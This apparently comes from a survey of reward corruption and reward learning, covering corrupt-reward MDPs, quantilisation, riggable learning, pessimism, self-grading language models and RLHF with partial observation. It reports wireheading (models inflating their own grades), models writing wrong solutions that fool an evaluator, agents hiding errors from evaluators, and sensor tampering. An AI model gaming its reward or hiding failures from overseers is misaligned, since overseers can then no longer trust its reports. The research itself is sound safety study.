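In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a fault in the shower inflates the reward a robot observes there, the robot can't check that reward against readings taken anywhere else. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent also receives reports about states other than its current one. For example, the robot could ask someone, while it is in the kitchen, how valuable it is to stand in the shower.

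An agent in state s sees a randomly chosen state s′ and a report, possibly blank, of the reward in s′. Corruption now depends on s, the state where the agent receives the report. If s is not corrupt, every report received there is either correct or blank.

According to Theorem 19, an agent that can reach every state will learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state s′, at least one of these conditions holds:

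- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from some safe state.
- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

The second condition works by majority vote. At most q of the reports can be wrong, so with 2q + 1 reports, at least q + 1 are right, and correct reports always agree.

Suppose that q = 1, so at most one room is corrupt, and the robot gets one report about the shower in the shower itself, one in the kitchen and one in the hall. The first gives a reward of 1 and the other two give 0. The true reward must be 0, because if it were 1, both the kitchen and the hall would be corrupt. If the robot had only the reports from the shower and the kitchen, either could be wrong. Two reports are enough only if they agree, so the robot needs three to be sure of learning the true reward.

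The reports have to be independent enough that no single fault affects more places than q allows. If the kitchen and the hall share a faulty intercom, q is at least 2 and the robot needs at least five reports. Language models that check one another can have this problem. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which one model sets tasks and another solves them, and the two increasingly agree on incorrect answers.

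The guaranteed bound on learning time is also very large. The proof uses an agent that moves at random until it has received every report, which gives a bound of 4D·k^(2D)·n³ steps for n states, k actions and an expected travel time of at most D between any two states. With 10 states, 4 actions and D = 5, this is about 21 billion steps, although a sensible agent would need far fewer.

Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare sources of evidence about reward:

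- Ordinary reward signals meet the condition only if there is no corruption at all.
- Careful human evaluations can meet it if the agent receives them in a safe place.
- Stories can meet it because someone can tell a story about almost any situation from almost anywhere.
- A person's actions may not meet it, since they mainly reveal the value of states that the person could soon reach.

An example with two states illustrates the problem for an agent that learns from human actions. Whenever the agent lets the person act in the second state, its sensors report that the person tries to stay there. Either the person prefers that state, or they are trying to leave and the sensors misreport the action. The person's attempts succeed half the time under both explanations, so the agent can't tell them apart. If it considers faulty sensors less likely, it will stay in the second state forever, even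 if the person wanted the first.

The condition fits faulty sensors better than mistaken evaluators. If the person who evaluates the shower is wrong about it, the robot will receive the same wrong evaluation in every room, so a majority vote will also be wrong.

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) puts language models in a corrupt reward MDP and gives them the extra evidence as a single verified record. The models detected a corrupt channel more easily than they recognised an accurate one. In one test, models also stated the correct reasoning but then acted greedily.

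### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that has only its own reward signal can reduce the damage from wrong readings by not aiming for the highest one. Everitt and colleagues take the idea of a quantilising agent from Jessica Taylor. This agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If many states are good and few are corrupt, it will probably pick a good one.

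In the easy environments described above, but without requiring any safe states, the best choice of δ limits the regret per step to 1 − (1 − √(q/n))², where n is the number of states. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06. Under the same conditions, the two Bayesian agents could lose almost 1 per step.

The 2017 experiments used a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and the remaining tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent completed 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step.

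| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The Q-learning agent observed an average reward of about 0.92 regardless of the number of goals, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. An agent that chose evenly among the goals and the corrupt tile would earn an average true reward of 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The quantilising agents came close to these figures with two or four goals, but two of them fell far short with one. Their results also varied widely between runs, since an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

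### When the agent can affect its own evidence

In a corrupt reward MDP, the corruption in each state is set in advance. But an agent that acts while still learning its reward may be able to influence what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and success as a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's.

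They define two properties that a learning process should have. A process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy doesn't change the reward function it should expect to end up with, averaged over all possible outcomes. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the reward function, or at least the probability of each candidate, so the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. Whether the child's process has these properties depends on what the child believes about the parents.

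| The child's belief | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

If the parents' answers are independent, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, and so can't make a particular answer more likely by choosing whom to ask. But when the parents disagree, the answer depends on which one the child asks, so no fact about the world determines it.

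Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Theorem 4 provides a partial converse: for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, as long as the set of possible environments is large enough. For the child with independent parents, the matching process uses these reward functions:

- If both parents would say "banker", the reward is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's.
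- If both would say "doctor", it is the reverse.
- If they would disagree, it is half of each.

When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the two possible rewards then equals the banker's reward, as in the original process.

The two processes lead to the same behaviour, so the equivalence does not make an unriggable process safe. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black according to a coin toss and earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns one if its side loses. The chance of ending up with a reward for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The program will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

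A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 under both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions, and the child knows that she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child will still ask her, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father.

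In a simulation of this example, agents moved around a small grid to ask a parent or collect a prize, and each step reduced their reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", an ordinary learning agent avoided asking. Until it asked, it weighted the two reward functions equally, so it went straight for the banker's prize, for an expected value of 4.9. Under the doctor's reward, it received −0.1.

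Armstrong and colleagues propose using a counterfactual to make a reward-learning process uninfluenceable. The agent's reward is the one it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy, such as going to the mother. When both parents would have said "doctor", an agent built this way went directly to the doctor's prize and earned 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the mother and earned 5.0. The ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and earned 2.45 when scored by the mother's answer.

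The counterfactual approach requires designers to define in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, and the agent must be able to work out what would have happened. Armstrong and colleagues also note that a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, though designers may want that ability to correct their mistakes.

### Reward as evidence about a fixed utility

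In 2016, Everitt and Hutter gave the name "value reinforcement learning" to treating rewards as evidence about the designer's fixed utility function. An agent that does only this and trusts its sensor values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would.

Under their remedy, the agent may take an action only if its predictions of the sensor's reward and of the designer's reward agree. This is similar to the requirement that a learning process be unriggable.

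Some tampering can pass this test. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the designer values a lost game at 1 or at −1. If it rewires its sensor to swap the two values, it still expects each with probability one half, so the action passes the test. The agent would then use its next reward to learn the opposite of what the designer wants. Everitt and Hutter rely on the assumption that an agent with nothing to gain from tampering will not tamper.

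Designers can set up the agent's predictions using states they know to be safe. They need at least as many of these states as the number of possible utility functions divided by the number of reward levels, so 10 utility functions and 7 reward levels require at least two. The method therefore depends on trusted states, much like the first condition for learning from decoupled feedback.

### Pessimism about what the reward means

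An agent that can't tell which explanation of its reward is correct could choose actions that are acceptable under all of them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that does this. It selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest.

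Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.9 to its reward being whatever a camera sees, and 0.1 to it being how satisfied its operators are. Tampering with the camera is worth 1 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, while doing its job is worth 0.8 under both. An agent that averages over the models values tampering at 0.91, so it tampers. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 keeps both models and values tampering at 0.1, so it does its job. With β = 0.85, it would keep only the camera model and tamper.

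Pessimism also removes the agent's reason to test the two models by tampering once. Cohen and colleagues later argued that such a test would lead an advanced agent to reject the model its designers intended. But an accident could provide the same evidence. If someone bumped the camera and the reward followed the picture, the model based on the operators' satisfaction would lose probability and might fall outside the set.

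Cohen and Hutter call their argument about tampering informal and do not claim to have settled the matter. They do prove a more general result (Theorem 11) about an agent that can hand decisions to a trusted mentor. If the agent is sufficiently pessimistic, it will probably not cause an event that has never happened before, even if its designers don't know how to describe that event.

The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. Before the event, nothing the agent sees can distinguish this model from the real world. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the model in its set, it will regard causing the event as worthless. If the agent initially gives this model probability w, the probability that it never causes the event when the event has not happened before is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w. If w is 0.001, β must be at least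 0.99999 to guarantee a probability of 99%.

The theorem assumes that the agent's models include the true one and are rich enough to represent the event. The agent asks its mentor less and less often, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor would. Nobody could run this agent with a realistic set of models, because the calculation is intractable. In 2022 Cohen and colleagues discussed risk aversion, imitation, quantilisation and inverse reinforcement learning as remedies for tampering, and raised concerns about all of them.

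### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly have language models evaluate their own answers, and sometimes train the models on those evaluations. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when the grade a model gives itself is its reward. Wireheading here means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.

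A simple lemma applies when an agent can always take an action that sets its reward to the maximum of 1, while honest work earns at most r < 1 per step on average. Taking the manipulating action now is then worth at least 1 − r more than working now, whatever the discount factor. A model that grades its own answers always has such an action, since it can give any answer a 1.

The experiment compared three conditions:

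- In Control, the model answered and received a reward based on an external measure of quality.
- In Honest, it also graded its answer, but the reward still came from the external measure.
- In Selfgrade, it graded its answer and received that grade as its reward.

Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They scored each summary by its overlap with reference summaries.

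On summarisation, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20. The models were overconfident about their summaries even in Honest, when the grade didn't count as reward: their average grade exceeded their average accuracy by about 0.55. Making the grade count in Selfgrade widened that gap by about 0.37, to about 0.92. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap in Selfgrade was only about 0.20. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the answers right.

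Honest and Selfgrade used identical prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of linking the grade to the reward. But a model could produce this result without understanding where its reward comes from, because training strengthens whatever earns more reward, and in Selfgrade a higher grade always earned more. Selfgrade's reward also contained no information about the quality of the answer. Africa and Ting caution that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect their reward, for example to influence whether people deploy them.

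A less direct form of self-evaluation can work for a while before it fails. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward depends on how an evaluator answers questions about the model's solutions, such as whether they are correct. When the model was its own evaluator, its accuracy improved at first. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write incorrect solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes".

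Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 10% of the prompts, or even just 1%, prevented the collapse. These prompts play a role similar to safe states, although no theorem guarantees that what the model learns from them will carry over to the other prompts. Stopping the training early also avoided the collapse, but it left the evaluator just as easy to fool.

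## Do rewards learned from human judgements track what people care about?

A language model that grades its own answers can raise its reward without improving the answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead ask people to compare answers, fit a separate reward model to their choices, and train the language model to score well under that reward model. The true reward here is the one behind the people's choices. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the observer infers a reward from choices, but the people are now judging behaviour other than their own.

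### Learning a reward from comparisons

A person sees two trajectories, A and B, and picks one. They may be two recordings of a robot or two answers to the same question. Most reward models assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If G is the return of a trajectory, meaning its total discounted reward, the probability of choosing A is

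P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

This is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with β = 1/λ. When β is 1, people pick the trajectory with the higher reward 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3.

To fit a reward model, developers start with a neural network that gives each trajectory a score. For each recorded comparison, they use the formula to calculate the probability of the person's actual choice, then adjust the network to raise that probability. Suppose the network scores A at 2 and B at 1. The formula then gives a 73% probability that the person chooses A and 27% that they choose B, so the adjustment is small if they chose A and larger if they chose B.

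Unlimited comparisons would reveal the exact probability for every pair of trajectories. If β is known, reversing the formula then gives the difference in return for each pair, which determines every trajectory's return up to one shared constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to Skalse and colleagues. The rewards of individual steps may remain ambiguous. For example, if two states always occur together, comparisons cannot show how much reward each contributes. But the best policy depends only on the returns, so the comparisons determine it.

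Comparisons can reveal preferences that an agent's own behaviour cannot. A farmer who compares recordings of a sunny season and a rainy one can say that they like sunny days, which the farmer's decisions could not reveal.

The result assumes that people score a trajectory by the rewards within it, rather than by what they expect to happen next, and that they see everything that happened.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

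People who rate a chatbot's answer often haven't seen the web pages it read or the commands it ran. Lang and colleagues study an evaluator who sees only some observations O(τ) of a trajectory τ. The evaluator has a belief B(τ′|O(τ)) about which trajectory τ′ produced them, and compares trajectories by their expected return under this belief. If a developer applies standard RLHF to these choices, the reward model learns

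G_obs(τ) = Σ_τ′ B(τ′|O(τ)) G(τ′)

This is how good the trajectory looks to the evaluator, and the trained agent will maximise it.

Lang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an agent that installs software and an evaluator who reads the log. In the first task, the agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics cards. It can add a command that hides error messages. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. In the second task, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves nothing in the log, so the evaluator can't distinguish success from skipping it. The agent can turn on detailed logging to show that it succeeded, but the evaluator dislikes long logs.

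Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6, or 5 with a long log. A visible failure is worth −2, a hidden one −3, and skipping the installation 0. The evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that silence means a hidden failure in the CUDA task, and a 10% chance that it means success in the NumPy task.

| Task | What the agent does | True value | Value as it looks to the evaluator |
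|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Installs, with errors visible | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CUDA | Installs, with errors hidden | 1.5 | 2.85 |
| CUDA | Skips it | 0 | −0.3 |
| NumPy | Installs, with normal logging | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| NumPy | Installs, with detailed logging | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| NumPy | Skips it | 0 | 0.6 |

In the CUDA task, the agent learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better by making the evaluator overestimate it more. With these numbers, the agent would stop hiding errors only if the evaluator thought that silence meant a hidden failure at least two-thirds of the time. In the NumPy task, the agent learns to produce long logs that nobody wants. This is overjustification, in which the agent gives up some true reward so that the evaluator underestimates it less.

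Theorem 4.5 shows that these two failures cover every case in which RLHF selects a worse policy because the evaluator's view is incomplete, as long as each state always produces the same observation. The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the best policy but has a lower true value, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger than the best policy's. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the selected policy must have a higher average overestimate or a lower average underestimate than the best policy. The same problem affects methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the agent on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

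The difficulty would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, but then the evaluator could calculate the agent's expected return without watching it.

### What a model of the evaluator's beliefs recovers

A developer who knew what the evaluator believed could account for those beliefs and keep the reward model from confusing false beliefs with goals. Lang and colleagues ask how much the developer could then learn from the evaluator's comparisons. Each choice reflects the average return over the trajectories the evaluator considers possible, so the developer looks for returns whose averages match the choices.

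This determines the true returns up to a constant and a set of changes called the ambiguity (Theorem 5.2). A change belongs to this set if some reward function could produce it and it averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees. Unlike potential shaping, these changes may alter which policy is best.

A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors. Suppose the evaluator considers both equally likely after a success. The average value of a success is 6 if both kinds are worth 6, but also if a success with error-hiding is worth 106 and one without it is worth −94. The evaluator would make the same choices in both cases, but an agent trained on the second set of values would always hide its errors. In the NumPy task, any change to the reward function that changes the returns would also change the evaluator's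 averages, so the comparisons determine every return up to a constant.

Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator on two versions each of a NumPy task and a CUDA task. Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four cases. A method that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in both versions of the NumPy task and one version of the CUDA task. The theory still predicted ambiguity in that CUDA version, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck.

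If there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns (Theorem 5.4). But the beliefs are hard to specify even approximately, because they vary from person to person and nobody forms beliefs about the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about only the features that matter to them. Developers could also pay for some evaluations in which people see everything or, if they could get reliable answers, let evaluators question the agent about what it did.

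### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

A reward model can learn the wrong reward from a limited set of comparisons, even when the evaluator sees everything and never makes a mistake. It may rely on a spurious feature, which accompanies what people value in the training data but is not the reason they value it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem.

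They used three simulated tasks in which a robot reaches for a target, feeds a patient with a spoon, or scratches an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a known true reward, so they could generate the comparisons automatically and measure the results exactly. They recorded 324 trajectories from a skilled robot, replacing its actions with random ones between 0% and 100% of the time. For each of the 52,326 possible pairs, they labelled the trajectory with the higher true reward as better. They then fitted a reward model to these labels and trained a new robot on it for a million steps.

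| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the unsuccessful robot scored higher on the learned reward than the robot trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, the scores were 277 and 124. The problem was therefore not simply that training had failed to maximise the learned reward.

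The reaching robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. In the recordings, high speed was weakly correlated with high reward, and the reward model learned this correlation. The feeding robot moved its spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Its success rate was much lower with only 780 comparisons, at 6%, but the other two tasks failed almost completely at every dataset size.

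Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot but didn't fix the feeding robot. The feeding robot's main error involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed as an input.

Reward learning also failed when the reward model lacked an input that the evaluator used. In a separate feeding test, Tien and colleagues hid the food's location from the reward model, although the simulated evaluator still took it into account. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time, against 97% when the reward model had the information. They also measured each learned reward's distance from the true one on the training data, using EPIC, which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores potential shaping and scale. The distance was 0.68 without the food information and 0.17 with it. The robot needed this information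 to learn the reward but could perform the task without it, since a robot that also couldn't observe the food but learned from the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

In the scratching task, the reward model had all the information it needed to recognise a scratch but could not combine it. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. Performance improved sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch. The situations the trained robot encountered were also closer to those in the training data, and the KL divergence between them, a measure of how much they differ, fell from 15.6 to 8.6.

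### Why optimisation finds errors that test data miss

The feeding error shows how a reward model can predict comparisons well but still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose x is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward is −|x|, but the reward model learns −x. If the spoon is always in front of the mouth in the recordings, the two rewards are identical there, so the reward model correctly predicts every new comparison from similar recordings. But a robot that maximises −x will move the spoon as far behind the head as it can. At x = −10, the learned reward is 10 and the true reward is −10.

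Test data measure a learned reward's average accuracy in familiar situations. But optimisation searches for the situations where the learned reward is highest, so it favours those where an error makes that reward too high. Even a small weight on speed can dominate the learned reward when a robot spins much faster than it ever did in the recordings.

Tien and colleagues found this pattern when they made the simulated evaluator noisy. In the feeding task, noisy labels reduced the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward from 0.17 to 0.14 on the training data, but increased it from 0.13 to 0.16 in the situations that arose during optimisation. Making the neural network larger had a similar effect in another test, reducing the distance from 0.23 to 0.21 on the training data but increasing it from 0.60 to 0.71 during optimisation.

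Tien and colleagues tried to keep the robot from straying too far from the training data by subtracting a penalty from the reward when it did, but the robot found ways to exploit the penalty as well and performed even worse. They also collected new comparisons from the robot's latest behaviour and retrained both the reward model and the robot, repeating this 50 times, but the robot still performed poorly. New comparisons can help only if they separate the feature people value from features that tend to occur with it. By contrast, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, reduced reward confusion by choosing comparisons about which the reward model was uncertain, and by using the fact that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

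### Reasons and rewritten answers

One way to find out which feature people care about is to ask them why they made a choice. Suppose a person always prefers a robot that picks up a large red cube to one that picks up a small blue cube. The person may care about size or colour, and more comparisons of the same kind can't show which. The explanation "because the cube is larger" could show that the reason is size.

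*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that uses such explanations. A language model turns the reason into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a second network turns each trajectory into a vector of the same length. ReCouPLe then splits each trajectory's vector into a part that lies along the reason's vector and a remainder at right angles to it. Both parts contribute to the reward, but during training the first part alone has to account for the person's choice. The stricter version of the method requires the remainder to contribute equally to both trajectories' rewards, while the looser version only requires its contributions to differ less between the two trajectories than the first part's do.

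In their main test, Hwang and colleagues made the larger cube always red in some tasks and always blue in others. They then swapped the colours and checked whether the reward model still scored the robot that handled the larger cube higher. The table shows how often it did in the picking task.

| Method | Two tasks, numerical inputs | Two tasks, images | Four tasks, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, picking task only | 54% | 17% | 17% |
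| Bradley–Terry, all tasks together | 60% | 17% | 53% |
| Bradley–Terry plus a separate score for the reason | 62% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63% | 43% | 96% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82% | 71% | 96% |

Robots trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also did better with the swapped colours than those trained on the other multi-task rewards. When Hwang and colleagues kept only a quarter of the reasons, the stricter version still scored 78% in the two-task test with numerical inputs.

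These results depended on the variety of tasks as well as the reasons. The network that represents trajectories starts with no link between the word "larger" and the size of a cube. If it were trained only on the picking task, it could place redness in the direction of "larger" and fit every choice. It can't do this for both tasks when the larger cube is red in one and blue in the other. The varied tasks therefore provide evidence that colour doesn't explain the choices, and the shared reason helps the method use that evidence. This also explains why adding tasks helped even the methods that ignored the reasons.

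Hwang and colleagues generated all the preferences and reasons automatically, and every reason was correct. Real people, however, may leave out part of what they care about, or give a reason that sounds better than the real one. The looser version is meant for cases in which a single reason doesn't explain every difference that matters. In another set of tasks with more varied reasons, it performed better than the stricter version when the background colour changed, by 79% to 71% in one task and 90% to 76% in the other.

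Instead of collecting reasons, developers can create comparisons in which only one quality changes. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this for language models with a method called Crome:

1. A language model lists the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse in one of these qualities, changing as little else as possible. The better version of each pair gets the higher label.
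3. The method also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is relevant any more, so the reward model learns to ignore remaining differences such as length and formatting.
4. Another reward model, trained only on the original comparisons, filters the new pairs. Crome keeps those that this model gets wrong or is unsure about.

Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The gains were as high as 13.2% on safety questions and 7.2% on reasoning. Developers don't have to list the spurious features in advance, which is useful because there may be many, but they have to trust the language model's list of qualities. If that list omits something people care about, the reward model won't learn it from the rewritten answers and may learn from the ties to ignore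 it.

### Finding the relevant features without labels for them

Other methods try to separate relevant features from spurious ones without asking people to identify them. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a good answer should reveal what the question was. Their method, CARP, trains a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the question from an answer. It trains on four answers to each question from different sources, so that differences in style should average out and what the answers share should reflect the question. A large reconstruction error suggests that an answer has strayed from the question.

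CARP uses this error s when it fits the reward model. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it replaces the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected answers with

r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

where k sets the strength of the adjustment. With enough data, the resulting reward equals the ordinary one minus k times s, so an answer loses reward if the question is hard to recover from it.

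The proof that s mostly ignores style assumes that an answer's representation is the sum of a part due to the question and a part due to style, and that the style doesn't depend on the question. In real answers, style can depend on the question. If mathematical questions usually receive long answers, for example, length helps the decoder recognise a mathematical question.

In tests, the decoder ranked the original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it identified the answer people preferred over a rejected one only about half the time. An answer can therefore be on topic and still be bad, and CARP depends on the human comparisons to detect this.

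On RewardBench, CARP raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model from 83.2% to 86.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 85.9%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, CARP reached 74.5% and RRM 75.5%. CARP reduced accuracy on safety questions at both sizes, because refusing a harmful request can look off-topic. Lu and colleagues turn the adjustment off when the chosen answer has a much larger error than the rejected one, but this only partly solves the problem.

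RewardBench accuracy is the same kind of measure that was high in Tien and colleagues' experiments. It covers a wider range of material than their test data, but it doesn't show what happens when a language model is optimised for high scores. Lu and colleagues ran a mild test of this by generating eight answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest reward. With a correction for length, the selected answers beat those of a reference model 49.9% of the time with CARP and 48.3% with the ordinary reward model. Without the correction, the figure was 41.0% for both. Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar test for Crome and found gains that persisted as the number of answers grew.

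Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, went further and trained language models on the rewards they had learned. Their method, CausalRM, divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a causal part and a non-causal part, and only the causal part can affect the reward. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes the representation to make the adversary fail. Another component must be able to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that neither becomes empty. A penalty limits how much information each part can hold.

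The adversary strips the non-causal part of anything that predicts preferences, whether or not it is spurious. If people in the training data happened to prefer longer answers, the adversary would remove information about length from the non-causal part. The penalty would then be the only pressure against keeping that information in the causal part.

CausalRM nevertheless resisted the spurious features it was tested on. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones during training, then added it to both kinds equally often in the test. This reduced an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by 1.7. CausalRM's reward also varied less with answer length than the rewards from two methods designed to correct for length or other named features.

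The improvements in ordinary accuracy were smaller. On mathematical questions from new datasets, CausalRM predicted 85.6% of comparisons correctly, while an ordinary reward model predicted 83.0%. A language model trained on CausalRM's reward answered 89.6% of such questions correctly, compared with 88.5% when trained with GoalRM, the strongest alternative, and 83.1% with the ordinary reward.

Yang and colleagues also took correct mathematical solutions and changed only the final answer, making it wrong. CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases and the ordinary model's in 65%, so even CausalRM's reward did not fall in about one case in seven.

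### When the causal part is identifiable

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when a method can recover the causal part exactly, apart from a reversible change in how it is written. It requires data from several environments, such as websites where people compare answers. The environments may differ only in their spurious features, and people's preferences must depend only on the causal ones. An answer's full representation must also determine both kinds of feature. Three further assumptions complete the theorem:

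- The environments vary enough that any event involving the spurious features has different probabilities in at least two of them.
- The learned causal part has the same distribution in every environment.
- The true causal features contain exactly the information needed to predict preferences, and the learned part contains enough to do so too.

Suppose answers are long on one website and short on another but equally accurate on both. If the learned part included length, its distribution would differ between the websites, which the second assumption rules out. The learned part can therefore depend only on accuracy. It must also preserve every distinction in accuracy that matters to people, because otherwise it would contain too little information to predict their preferences.

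If answers on one website were also more accurate than on the other, the theorem would not apply. A method that forced the learned part to look the same on both websites might discard information about accuracy.

CausalRM doesn't carry out the procedure the theorem describes. It trains on one pooled set of comparisons, without comparing environments or making the learned part look the same across them. Yang and colleagues suggest using controlled changes across several environments in future work. Their experiments are direct evidence of CausalRM's robustness to length and to a stock phrase, which they could vary separately from answer quality. If correct answers sounded more confident than incorrect ones in every available dataset, a reward model could rely on confidence and pass any test drawn from the same data. A language model trained on that reward could then learn to sound confident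 when it was wrong.

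## Can the aims of a language model be inferred from its behaviour?

After developers train a language model on a reward, an observer can try to infer the reward from what the model writes. The true reward could mean the one the developers used in training, or whatever the trained model now pursues, if it pursues anything. These can differ, but researchers who test methods for inferring rewards treat the training reward as the true one, because it is the only one they know exactly.

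### Text as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as an MDP. The state is the text so far, starting with the prompt, and the action is the next token. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model outputs "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". A trajectory is the whole sequence, which ends at an end-of-text marker or a length limit.

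Estimation error is a smaller obstacle with language models than in most uses of IRL. The observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities, but with a language model the observer knows them in advance, because choosing a token just adds it to the text. The observer can also collect as many samples as they can pay for and, if the model is open, read the exact probability of every token.

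But these fixed dynamics also prevent an observer from learning more by changing what the actions do, as is possible with other agents, because a token can only extend the text. The dynamics are this simple only while the model writes alone. If it searches the web or runs a command, the result becomes part of the text, and the observer again needs to know how the outside world responds.

### Some reward fits every model

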